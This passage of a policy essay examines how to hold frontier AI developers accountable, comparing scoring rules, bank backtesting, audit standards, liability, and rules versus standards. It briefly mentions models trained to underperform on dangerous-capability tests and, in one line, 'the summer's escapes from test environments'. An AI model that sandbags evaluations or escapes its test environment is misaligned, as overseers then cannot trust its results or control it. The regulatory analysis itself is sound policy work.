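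The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If a developer believes the chance is q but states p, its expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so overstating or understating the chance makes the expected score worse.

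Some plausible scoring rules fail this test. If the scorer used the plain gap instead of its square, a developer that believed there was a 30 percent risk would expect a score of 0.42 for reporting that belief and 0.30 for reporting no risk. Because lower scores are better, the rule would reward the developer for denying a risk it believed in.

Even a proper scoring rule can penalize errors in small probabilities too lightly. If a developer puts the chance of serious misuse at 1 in 1,000 when the true figure is 1 in 50, the error worsens its Brier score by less than 0.0004 points per forecast on average, although misuse is 20 times more likely than it claimed. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalizes such errors more heavily and gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who called an event impossible before it happened. It would suit forecasts of dangerous events better, but it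 still requires some events to score.

### How bank regulators test loss models

Bank regulators have scored predictions for decades. Banks that trade securities can use their own models to estimate their possible losses, and the estimates help determine how much capital they must hold against losses. A bank therefore saves money by underestimating its risk, much as an AI developer can release a model sooner by underestimating a danger. In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international group of banking regulators, set out a test for the banks' models in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"*.

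Each day, the bank's model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. A day with a bigger loss counts as an exception. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. Every quarter, the regulator counts the exceptions from the previous twelve months and puts the bank in one of three zones.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier, 1996 | Capital multiplier, current text |
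|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Yellow (now called amber) | 5–9 | 3.40–3.85 | 1.70–1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The multiplier converts the model's estimate into a capital requirement. The lower multipliers in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* apply to a different measure of loss, but under both versions a bank in the red zone needs a third more capital than one in the green zone.

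If a sound model has a 1 percent chance of an exception each day and the days are independent, the binomial formula gives an 89.2 percent chance of four or fewer exceptions in 250 days. The other 10.8 percent is the chance of landing in the yellow zone or worse, so the test wrongly flags about one sound model in nine each year. Only about 3 in 10,000 reach the red zone.

The test also misses bad models. Losses should exceed a model's estimates on only 1 percent of days. A model whose losses exceed them on 3 percent of days still has a 12.8 percent chance of staying in the green zone after a full year of daily results. At 2 percent of days, the chance is 43.9 percent, so the regulator would overlook nearly half of such models.

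This is why the committee used three zones instead of a single cut-off. In the yellow zone, the bank has to show that its model is sound, and its explanation matters. A programming error or a system that left out an overseas office is serious, but an unexpected market move may be bad luck, which the committee did not want to penalise. In the red zone, the increase is almost automatic. The committee admitted that its test was crude but preferred it to "a purely judgmental standard". Human judgment comes in only after the count has been used to identify which banks have to explain themselves.

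An AI regulator could copy that division of labour, but it would have trouble collecting as many results. A developer that released a major model every month would need almost 21 years to produce 250. Assuming that the results are independent would also cause problems. The committee recognised that a sudden change in the markets could produce many exceptions in a few weeks for a single reason, and ten failures of closely related AI models could likewise all come from one mistake.

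### Looking for a pattern in old estimates

Accountants have far fewer results to work with. Their international standard on estimates, ISA 540, requires auditors to review how a company's earlier estimates turned out. The Auditing and Assurance Standards Council's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)* (2019) reproduces this standard. Auditors use last year's outcome mainly to decide how far to trust the people making this year's estimate, which is a different purpose from that of the check on later events in the American standard AS 2501.

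Suppose a bank expects to lose $100 million on its loans in each of five years, and the losses turn out to be $108 million, $105 million, $111 million, $104 million and $107 million. Each estimate may have been reasonable, but if errors were equally likely in both directions, all five would be too low only once in 32 times. The auditor has grounds to suspect optimism or a weak method, and to ask for stronger evidence for the sixth estimate.

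The review is "not intended to call into question judgments" that were appropriate on the information available at the time. A gap between an estimate and the outcome counts as an error in the earlier accounts only if it comes from information the company had or could reasonably have obtained.

The same approach would work for the invented developer, whose biology test has a threshold of 70. Suppose the developer predicts scores of 40, 48 and 55 for three new models before testing them, and they score 47, 56 and 62. Three underestimates prove little, since chance alone would produce them one time in eight. After six in a row, a reviewer should distrust a prediction of 66 for the next model, because the usual error of seven or eight points would put the actual score over the threshold. The reviewer can conclude this without finding any earlier decision unreasonable.

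This use of scoring looks the easiest to adopt because it only requires developers to record predictions before they see the results, and nobody has to penalize a single miss.

### How little a quiet record proves

AI safety laws are mostly about catastrophes, which are so rare that a scorer has almost none to count. Suppose a developer claims that each of its releases has less than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that none has caused one so far. If the true chance were 1 percent, the probability that n independent releases would all avoid catastrophe would be 0.99ⁿ. To reject that possibility with 95 percent confidence, 0.99ⁿ must be at most 0.05. This means n must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99), or just over 298, so the developer needs 299 releases without a catastrophe.

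The number of cases needed without a failure is roughly three divided by the claimed risk, so a claim of less than 0.1 percent needs about 3,000, and a claim of less than 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. The Basel figures show the same problem. A model with a true exception rate of 1 percent has an 8.1 percent chance of going 250 days without an exception, so even a year without exceptions would not quite support the claim that the rate is lower than 1 percent.

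If the industry released 50 frontier models a year, it would take six years to reach 300 and 60 years to reach 3,000. Those releases would not be independent, since successive models share training methods and safeguards. Newer models are also more capable, so the fact that an old model caused no harm is weak evidence about a new one.

A regulator who doesn't insist on 95 percent confidence still learns very slowly. Suppose the regulator starts out thinking the developer and the reviewer are equally likely to be right. The developer puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 per release, and the reviewer puts it at 1 in 50. A release without an incident is slightly more likely if the developer is right (0.999 against 0.98), so each one raises the odds in the developer's favour by about 2 percent. It would take around 156 such releases for the odds to reach 20 to 1.

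A catastrophe can discredit a claim of safety long before a clean record could support one. Suppose a developer claimed a risk of 1 in 10,000 per release and a catastrophe followed one of its first 20 releases. If the claim were correct, the chance of a catastrophe that early would have been only 0.2 percent. This evidence would come only after the public had suffered the catastrophe.

### Forecasts that come due within months

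The obvious remedy is to score developers on things that happen more often. Their decisions already contain forecasts, usually without numbers. When Anthropic added protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, it could have stated, say, a 20 percent chance that six more months of testing would show the model had reached the threshold. A reviewer could then have scored that forecast against the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk, and it could have made a similar forecast then.

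Forecasts of the next model's test results are the quickest to check, but they have to specify the scoring method in advance. Astra's laboratory score depended heavily on how OpenAI counted refusals, so a developer that could choose the method afterwards could make either of two very different forecasts come true. It would be better for someone other than the developer to run the test, because a developer that predicted 62 has little reason to keep trying new prompts once the model scores 62.

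A forecast of how long a safeguard will last helps show whether a mitigation is adequate. The hypothetical developer could state a 70 percent chance that its biology filters will withstand 90 days of attacks by paid outsiders. It would have to include the number of attackers and the prize in the forecast, because otherwise it could protect its score by offering a prize as small as $500. If it made this prediction for ten sets of filters and attackers broke eight of them within two weeks, a reviewer would know before anyone was hurt that the developer overestimates its safeguards.

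Incident counts are closer to real harm but much easier to distort, since a company that monitors less will find fewer incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns of underreporting in Europe, partly because lawyers can't be sure which incidents companies have to report. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. It also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. A developer that predicted zero reported incidents could earn a perfect score by reporting none, so someone other than the developer would have to count them.

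A developer could also pad its record with easy questions. A hundred forecasts that give a 1 percent chance to events that obviously won't happen produce a Brier score of 0.0001. The reviewer should choose the questions and compare the developer with other forecasters who answered the same ones.

### Taking the forecasts away from developers

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that a government agency, or another body outside the companies, build several AI forecasting systems and let them read the code, training records and research notes of every frontier developer. Each system would estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next one to twelve months if the company carried on as planned. A high estimate would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause in frontier development until the estimate came down.

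Disasters are too rare to test these estimates against, so the systems would also forecast more frequent events, such as release dates, the benchmark results of unreleased models, and security incidents short of disaster. Before relying on the systems, the agency would compare their accuracy with that of human forecasters.

Abaluck wants every forecast to be as precise as a contract on a betting market. One example concerns the release of a future OpenAI model before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. The forecast comes true if an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 and access to the model was a necessary or substantial cause. Most of this is easy to check, but experts could argue for years about causation.

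AI forecasters may not be good enough yet. Abaluck analysed results from ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting, and found that the best models had improved since 2024. They appeared roughly level with the median member of the public but still behind superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusual accuracy. To avoid rewarding luck, Abaluck chose models by their earlier scores, then measured them on later questions and adjusted for difficulty. A regulator comparing developers would need the same precautions, because the developer with the best score in one year has probably been a little lucky.

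A tripwire also gives developers a reason to understate risk. Suppose a stated risk above 1 percent blocks a release, and the developer believes the risk is 5 percent. If it states 0.5 percent instead, its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.002, and it can launch. A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only when the forecaster has no larger incentive to misreport, which is a good reason for Abaluck to rely on outside evaluators.

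If the outside evaluators' high estimate of the risk stops a release, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm. Only the releases they considered fairly safe would go ahead and produce results, so evaluators who were much too cautious might never learn that they were.

### What scored forecasts about AI have shown

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has scored outside forecasters on questions close to the ones developers face. Its *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall.

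Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent to the results that AI models later achieved on three tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The superforecasters had given 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent. Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these would earn average Brier scores of about 0.50 and 0.77, both far worse than answering 50 percent each time. But anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would get all three wrong, so the misses probably share a cause and are closer to one error than to three.

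A later exercise was closer to the judgment in the invented example. In 2025 an organisation called Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to AI models improved people's laboratory skills, and forecasters tried to predict the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. This is a single trial, but it suggests that a regulator shouldn't assume the best virologists are also the best at predicting how much AI will help a novice.

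After seeing the trial's results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They thought the chance would be about twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI. A regulator could use forecasts like these to turn a measurable result into an estimate of catastrophic risk.

The weak point is the link between AI capabilities and the risk of harm, which nobody has scored. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median of 46 experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. They raised it to 1.5 percent assuming AI had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A reviewer can check whether AI has matched the virologists, but checking whether the risk then rose fivefold would take centuries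 of observation.

Accuracy on near-term questions also doesn't settle whose long-term forecasts are right. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38 percent for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, while the AI experts' median was 3 percent. The superforecasters and the experts did about equally well on the questions resolved so far, so their scores give little reason to prefer either estimate.

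A regulator can learn more from a poor prediction record than from a good one. A developer that keeps misjudging its next model's test results doesn't understand its technology as well as it thinks, so it deserves less trust when it estimates the chance of a catastrophe. A developer that predicts test results well may still misjudge that chance, which is harder to estimate and matters most.

### Making developers pay without judging their care

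Strict liability relies most on outcomes, because the developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, a court asks whether the developer took reasonable care, and a developer that did owes nothing. A court applying strict liability still has to establish who caused the harm, but it does not have to decide whether 62 was a fair score or whether the filters were good enough.

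American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that frontier AI could conceivably qualify, although courts are reluctant to add to the list. It also notes that strict liability weakens a company's motive to avoid finding and recording dangers, because the company has to pay for the harm whether or not it knew about them.

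The economic argument is that a developer knows more about its model than any court and will take the right precautions if it bears the full cost of getting them wrong. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) sets out this argument in simple mathematical terms. A firm spends x on care, the chance of an accident p(x) falls as x rises, and an accident does harm L. The socially best level of care minimizes x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, this sum is also the firm's own expected cost, so the firm chooses that level without anyone checking. It also weighs the remaining expected harm when deciding whether to go ahead at all, whereas a firm that avoids liability under a negligence rule does not.

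The argument fails when the harm exceeds the firm's assets. A firm worth y can't pay more than y, so it minimises x + p(x)y instead. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the most it can lose is $100 million.

An AI developer could be in the same position. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. This would reduce the expected harm by $100 million, so the safeguard is worth its cost to society. But a developer worth $30 billion can't pay more than that in damages, so the safeguard reduces its expected payments by only $30 million, and the developer does without it.

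Negligence works better here. If courts treat the safeguard as part of reasonable care, a developer expects to pay $60 million if it skips the safeguard and only $50 million if it installs it, so it installs it. Shavell shows that this holds more generally, because proper care removes all of a firm's liability under negligence but only makes liability less likely under the strict rule. Negligence has limits too, since a developer worth $20 billion would skip the safeguard under both rules. But for negligence to work, a court has to know that the safeguard was part of reasonable care, and strict liability was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

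Dari Mattiacci (2003) argues that the effect of limited assets depends largely on how a precaution works. A precaution that cut the damage from a catastrophe from $100 billion to $50 billion would save nothing for the developer with $30 billion in assets, because either amount would bankrupt it.

Compulsory insurance could make up some of the difference. If the insurer can see how careful the developer is and sets premiums accordingly, the developer pays for the full expected harm. If the insurer can't, full cover may leave the developer less careful than before, because the developer no longer risks even its own assets. Insurers would therefore need the ability to judge safeguards, which regulators lack. The United States created compulsory insurance for civilian nuclear power in 1957, but van der Merwe and colleagues warn that insurers might find AI catastrophes too uncertain and too large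 to cover, and would usually insist on a cap. A law could instead admit only developers with enough assets, a remedy Shavell (2005) studied separately. That would shut out smaller firms that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case.

Liability's effect on a developer also depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. A developer that wrongly believes the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 will hardly change its plans, however much it would have to pay. van der Merwe and colleagues fear that the companies most eager to release models could be the ones that most underestimate the danger. Lawsuits would correct their estimates slowly, since a final judgment can take years or even decades and most cases settle first.

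One of the remedies Shavell lists is direct regulation of safety, which requires a firm to take specified precautions before it starts, whatever its assets. The value of such regulation depends on whether the regulator can work out which precautions to require.

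## The case for fixed standards and approval in advance

Process review, peer review and scored predictions all examine a decision that a developer has already made. Supporters of fixed standards think this is too late when the harm could be catastrophic. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, a finding two years later that its developer was careless won't undo the deaths. The threat of paying damages also does little to deter a company when the harm would far exceed its assets.

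Supporters of fixed standards also object that developers write the tests they have to pass. The hypothetical developer chose its biology test, set the threshold at 70, scored the model at 62 and earned the revenue from the release. Even honest staff would have a reason to prefer a threshold of 70 to one of 60.

Requiring approval in advance shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer. Suppose the evidence shows only that the model's true score is between 60 and 74. A regulator reviewing the release afterwards would have to prove that the developer's conclusion was unreasonable, and it couldn't, because 62 is inside that range. A developer seeking approval first would have to show that the score was below 70, and because it couldn't, it would have to delay the release.

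The best-known success of approval in advance comes from medicine. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She did not know that it caused birth defects, but she held up approval because the evidence of safety was thin. She was still asking for more evidence in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to malformed limbs. Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. Kelsey applied a broad standard, that a drug must be safe, and no bright-line rule required her to refuse, so a law can require approval in advance and still leave the decision to judgment.

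A common rule would also protect careful developers from their rivals. The chief executive who refused a two-day rerun did so because a competitor was about to launch. If the law had required both companies to finish their tests, waiting would have put the company at much less of a disadvantage.

### Four proposals from 2026

Four recent American proposals would move some of these decisions from developers to government. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law. California's government released recommendations in November, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei,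 2026). A week later, a California senator introduced a bill backed by the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

| Proposal | What becomes a rule | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| ARI's blueprint | Which dangers a framework must cover, minimum standards for it, filing deadlines | What the minimum should be, where the developer sets its thresholds, whether a disputed safeguard is adequate |
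| California's recommendations | Baseline standards, outside testing at every stage | What the baselines require, when a danger justifies a shutdown |
| The attorney general's bill | Monthly reports on computing power, limits on its use | How to classify each use, how tight the limits should be |
| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments, outside testing, a waiting period between models | Whether a model is much stronger than the last, whether a training run is too risky |

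ARI's blueprint is the most detailed. It covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would still write their own safety frameworks, including the thresholds, but a regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks. It would revise those standards on a fixed cycle and could never lower the level of safety already required.

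Government examiners would check whether each developer follows its framework (compliance assurance) and whether that framework meets the federal minimum (adequacy assurance). Accredited private firms might eventually take over much of the compliance assurance, but ARI would never let the government delegate adequacy assurance. An Illinois auditor mostly does not have to judge adequacy.

The blueprint comes closest to approval in advance in its treatment of disputes. If someone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer must halt further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved. In the invented example, an examiner who doubted the biology filters could stop the release without first proving that they would fail. ARI doesn't specify who may raise a dispute, but if any examiner can, the most cautious one effectively decides whether the developer may proceed.

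In an emergency, senior officials could halt a developer's work at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The 72-hour deadline is a bright-line rule, but deciding whether to issue the order would be about as hard as any judgment developers now make.

ARI also asserts that the Trump administration already regularly blocks frontier releases on unspecified criteria. If so, the United States has a form of advance approval without fixed standards. A company blocked this way can't tell what it would have to change, and nobody can later check whether the official decided well.

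California's recommendations go further in some respects. The state would set baselines for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The governor's summary contains no test, pass mark or cap, so the hardest choices have yet to be made. Governor Gavin Newsom has begun to organise the reviewers by signing SB 813 and AB 1405, the bills on independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors. The rest needs new legislation, and *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly.

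The attorney general's bill regulates computing power, which is easier to count. Each month, large developers would publish how they divide it between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. The state's emergency services office could cap the computing power used to build more capable systems, require a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. It would first have to make findings and consider less burdensome options. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill targets the five fastest-moving companies, and the office would adjust the caps every quarter.

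Evaluators can measure how much computing power a developer uses, but often not what it is used for. Suppose a developer spends 60 percent of its computing power on customers, 30 percent on research and 10 percent on reducing risk, and the state requires 15 percent for reducing risk. The developer could comply by relabeling a sixth of its research as risk reduction. Work that makes a model more reliable could honestly be counted as either, so the evaluators would need to understand the research before they could verify the reported percentages.

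Amodei's plan combines mandatory risk assessments and outside testing with evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could also block risky training. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. It is easy to check whether a developer waited, but someone must first decide whether the new model is much stronger.

Amodei opposes a general pause. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, and that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible. On that view, a 90-day wait is much too short, however easy it is to enforce.

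### Reasons to wait before writing rules

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that senators were discussing a "duty of care" for developers. This would be another principles-based rule rather than a detailed one, but it would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives the main argument for this kind of law. Governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. California's SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by producing evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose their reasons, and public bodies verify the companies' claims.

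OpenAI's biology tests show why early rules worry people, since two of them may already be too easy. If a 2024 law had made those two the legal standard, it would probably now classify almost every new frontier model as dangerous, and the tests would no longer help distinguish between models. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar point about rules tied to a model's features. (Ball has since joined OpenAI.) Few legislatures revise technical rules as quickly as AI has improved. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could hardly program at all four years earlier and now does most of the programming at the biggest developers.

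ARI proposes putting the standards in regulations that an agency revises. Developers would have to report every quarter on how far they have automated their research, so that the agency learns when its standards are falling behind. This helps, but the agency still has to revise the standards quickly enough to keep up.

The two sides disagree partly about timing. Ziosi and the other writers accept that California should legislate further after SB 53, and that it needs better evaluation and a response to self-improving AI, but they want to gather evidence first. Their opponents think the summer's escapes from test environments already provided enough evidence.

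*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a middle course. Lawmakers would start mainly with high-level principles, have regulators and outside parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently build up the regulator's expertise. As good practice became clear, the regulator would turn more of it into rules. The level of detail could vary by requirement, so a law might set a reporting deadline immediately but leave open for years what counts as adequate mitigation.

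The method for counting refusals is a good candidate for an early rule, because it alone decided whether Astra's laboratory score was above or below OpenAI's indicative threshold. Regulators could already require developers to use the more cautious method, or to publish both scores. They would find it far harder to write a rule for how much effort a developer must put into drawing out a model's abilities.

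The proposal depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if some are wrong. They assume, among other things, that risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are immature, that developers' incentives differ from the public's, and that regulators can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The first two still look right, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both based important conclusions on surveys of fewer than 20 people.

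The last assumption is harder to test, because California's SB 53 and New York's act adopt the principles without most of the close oversight that was supposed to justify the freedom Schuett and colleagues would give developers.

### When rules are cheaper than standards

The legal economist Louis Kaplow gave the standard analysis of this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. A rule's author does this before people act, while a judge applying a standard does it afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because everyone they cover has to predict what a judge will decide, and each judge has to investigate the question again.

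Rules become cheaper relative to standards as the same question comes up more often. Suppose a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, while a standard costs S to write and s to apply. Over n cases, the rule is cheaper when R + rn is less than S + sn, or when n is greater than (R − S) ÷ (s − r).

Suppose a detailed rule for biology testing costs $20 million to develop and $500,000 to apply to each release. A broad duty to test adequately costs $1 million to write, but each release then needs a $3 million expert review. The rule is cheaper in total if it covers at least eight releases. If the industry makes ten covered releases a year and the rule lasts a year, the rule costs $25 million and the broad duty costs $31 million. If new models make the test useless after six months, the rule covers only five releases and costs $22.5 million, while the broad duty costs $16 million.

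These invented figures leave out the harm from bad decisions, which Kaplow also counts. A standard guides people only if they can predict how a court will apply it, and a developer that guesses wrong about a dangerous model may do damage that no later judgment can repair. This favours rules even when there are few releases, if the regulator knows enough to write good ones. If it doesn't, developers may comply with a bad rule and stop looking for the danger.

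Kaplow also points out that rules can be complex. A speed limit could vary with ice, traffic and visibility, the same factors a judge would consider. Many complaints that rules are too crude apply only to simple rules. A biology rule could set different thresholds for models with and without access to laboratory software, though each added condition makes the rule more expensive to write and quicker to go out of date.

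A standard can also turn into rules as courts decide cases, but only if the decisions are public. Once a court has held that an unfinished test is inadequate, the next developer knows to finish it. A regulator that settles every dispute in confidence repeats the same analysis each time, and the industry learns very little from the settlements.

### Enron and the 3 percent line

Critics of bright-line rules often cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron did business through hundreds of separate entities and wanted to keep their debts off its balance sheet. Accounting practice allowed this if an independent investor controlled the entity and put in equity worth at least 3 percent of its assets. An entity with $100 million in assets could borrow $97 million if an outsider risked the other $3 million. Guidance had described 3 percent as a minimum that might be too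 low for riskier deals, but companies came to treat it as enough.

The 3 percent line measured risk badly. An outsider with $3 million at stake can absorb only a small loss, and in many deals Enron bore most of the risk through guarantees or promises of its own shares. Its accountants could discuss whether an entity had reached 3 percent without asking who would pay if it failed.

Enron eventually missed even that target. In 1997 it created an entity called Chewco to buy a pension fund's $383 million stake in a joint venture. Chewco needed about $11.5 million of outside equity, and most of it came from Barclays loans. Barclays required $6.6 million in cash as security, so more than half of the supposed equity was not at risk. When this came out in 2001, Enron had to add Chewco and the joint venture to its accounts. The correction cut Enron's reported profit by $405 million over four years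 and raised its reported debt for 2000 by $628 million.

Enron is therefore evidence for both sides. The 3 percent rule encouraged companies to design deals around it, but it also made Enron's violation clear. Nobody had to show that Enron's judgment about risk was unreasonable, only that the required equity was missing. Enron's lawyers could have defended Chewco for years if the standard had been a broad duty to present debts fairly.

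American accountants responded in 2003 with a test that depended more on who would bear an entity's losses, but they kept a numerical threshold. The new guidance presumed that equity below 10 percent was too little unless the company could show otherwise. A biology rule could work the same way, with a score above 60 creating a presumption that the model is dangerous, which the developer could rebut with evidence. A developer that trained its model to score 59 without removing the underlying skill would still be subject to a broader duty.

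### British regulation before and after 2008

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) made the best-known attempt to regulate by principles. From 2001 it had 11 principles, including a duty to treat customers fairly, alongside thousands of pages of rules. By 2007 it was promising to rely less on rules and more on principles.

Julia Black, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, described several paradoxes in principles-based regulation in 2008. Firms want both freedom and certainty, so they ask for guidance until the guidance resembles a rulebook. A vague duty can make a nervous firm more cautious than a precise one would. The approach also needs trust between firms and the regulator, which its supporters hope it will create.

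Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, suffered a run in September 2007. The FSA's internal review found that its supervisors had failed to examine the bank closely and kept poor records. In March 2009 the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, conceded that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

The financial crisis is weaker evidence against principles-based regulation than that remark suggests. Detailed international rules governed how much capital Northern Rock had to hold, and less than three months before the run on the bank, the FSA approved a change of method that lowered the requirement. The United States relied more on detailed rules and also had a severe banking crisis. The FSA's clearest failure was that it seldom checked how the bank was using its freedom, and a lack of such checks is also the main weakness of the American state AI laws.

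Britain responded with tighter capital rules and more intrusive supervision, but it did not replace judgment with fixed rules. The agency that took over bank supervision in 2013 describes its approach as based on judgment. The agency responsible for conduct kept the old principles and in 2023 added a twelfth, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

### When it is fair to apply a principle to the past

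A company can follow every specific rule and still breach a broad principle, which may seem unfair to the company. British banks challenged this in court after selling millions of insurance policies meant to cover loan payments if the borrower lost a job or fell ill. Many customers didn't need the policy or could never have claimed on it.

In 2010 the FSA told firms to judge complaints about past sales against its principles as well as its detailed sales rules. The British Bankers' Association challenged this in court, arguing that the detailed rules already set out what a seller had to do, and that firms shouldn't owe compensation for breaching a principle when customers had no right to sue over the breach. The High Court rejected these arguments in April 2011, holding that the principles always applied and that the detailed rules added to them. Banks eventually paid more than £38 billion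 in compensation.

The decision was fair in one important respect, because the duty to treat customers fairly was already in force when the banks made the sales. Selling unemployment cover to someone who could never claim on it was plainly unfair at the time. The decision is harder to justify for a seller that followed every detailed rule and learned only years later what else the FSA thought fairness required.

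In its enforcement guide, the FSA sensibly accepted that firms should be able to predict, when they act, whether their conduct would breach a principle, and promised not to punish them under later, higher standards. How much justification a regulator needs also depends on what it is asking for. Making a seller refund a customer who bought a worthless policy requires less justification than fining the seller.

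Suppose the state sets the biology threshold at 70 and the hypothetical developer releases a model that scores 62. If its staff knew that the model had run out of time on a third of the questions, the developer could have predicted that relying on the score would breach a duty to assess risk adequately. A regulator could fairly penalise it, even though it complied with the threshold. If instead the model scored 80 on a better test invented a year later, a penalty would be unfair. The regulator could still order stronger safeguards, because that would address the current danger without blaming anyone for the past.

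### What a rule-heavy law would still leave to judgment

Suppose the state goes further and prescribes the whole procedure. It chooses the biology questions, gives the model twice as much time as a human expert, counts every refusal as a correct answer, and prohibits release if the score is 70 or above. The invented model scores 66, which is below the limit, and an auditor could confirm in an afternoon that the test followed the procedure and that the score is correct.

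The auditor still wouldn't know whether the developer had tried to get a high score. The developer might have used clumsy prompts, or trained the model to do badly on questions that resembled the test. One of its scientists might have seen the model do much better when it had access to a laboratory database that the rule never mentioned. The state can add a rule for each trick it discovers, but to cover the others it needs a general duty of honest testing, and somebody has to judge whether the developer met that duty.

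The prescribed test also covers only the danger it was designed to detect. A developer whose model passes in biology may have noticed something alarming in chemistry. If the state allows models that score above 70 when they have adequate filters, which it probably will if it wants anyone to use them in medicine, someone must again judge whether the filters are adequate.

Fixed standards also require new judgments from government officials, who have to choose 70 over 60, decide when the test is out of date, grant exceptions and order shutdowns. Their mistakes could do more harm than a single developer's, since every company would follow the same bad threshold. Officials should therefore record their reasons and the objections they heard, just as a developer should. If an official approves a model that scored 66 and it later contributes to an attack, investigators who already know about the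 attack will have to decide whether the official was careless.

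## Whether reviewers who know the outcome can judge fairly

An investigator who reviews a decision after an attack knows the outcome, which the people who made the decision did not. Psychologists distinguish two errors that this knowledge can cause. Hindsight bias is overestimating how foreseeable an event was after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is judging a decision more harshly because it turned out badly.

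Suppose somebody misuses the hypothetical model that scored 62 on its biology test. A reviewer with hindsight bias thinks the developer should have seen a 20 percent chance of misuse, when the evidence at the time supported 2 percent. A reviewer with outcome bias may accept the 2 percent and still grade the release lower than an identical one that nobody misused. A written estimate from before the release would help correct the hindsight bias but do little about the outcome bias.

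### How foreseeable things look afterwards

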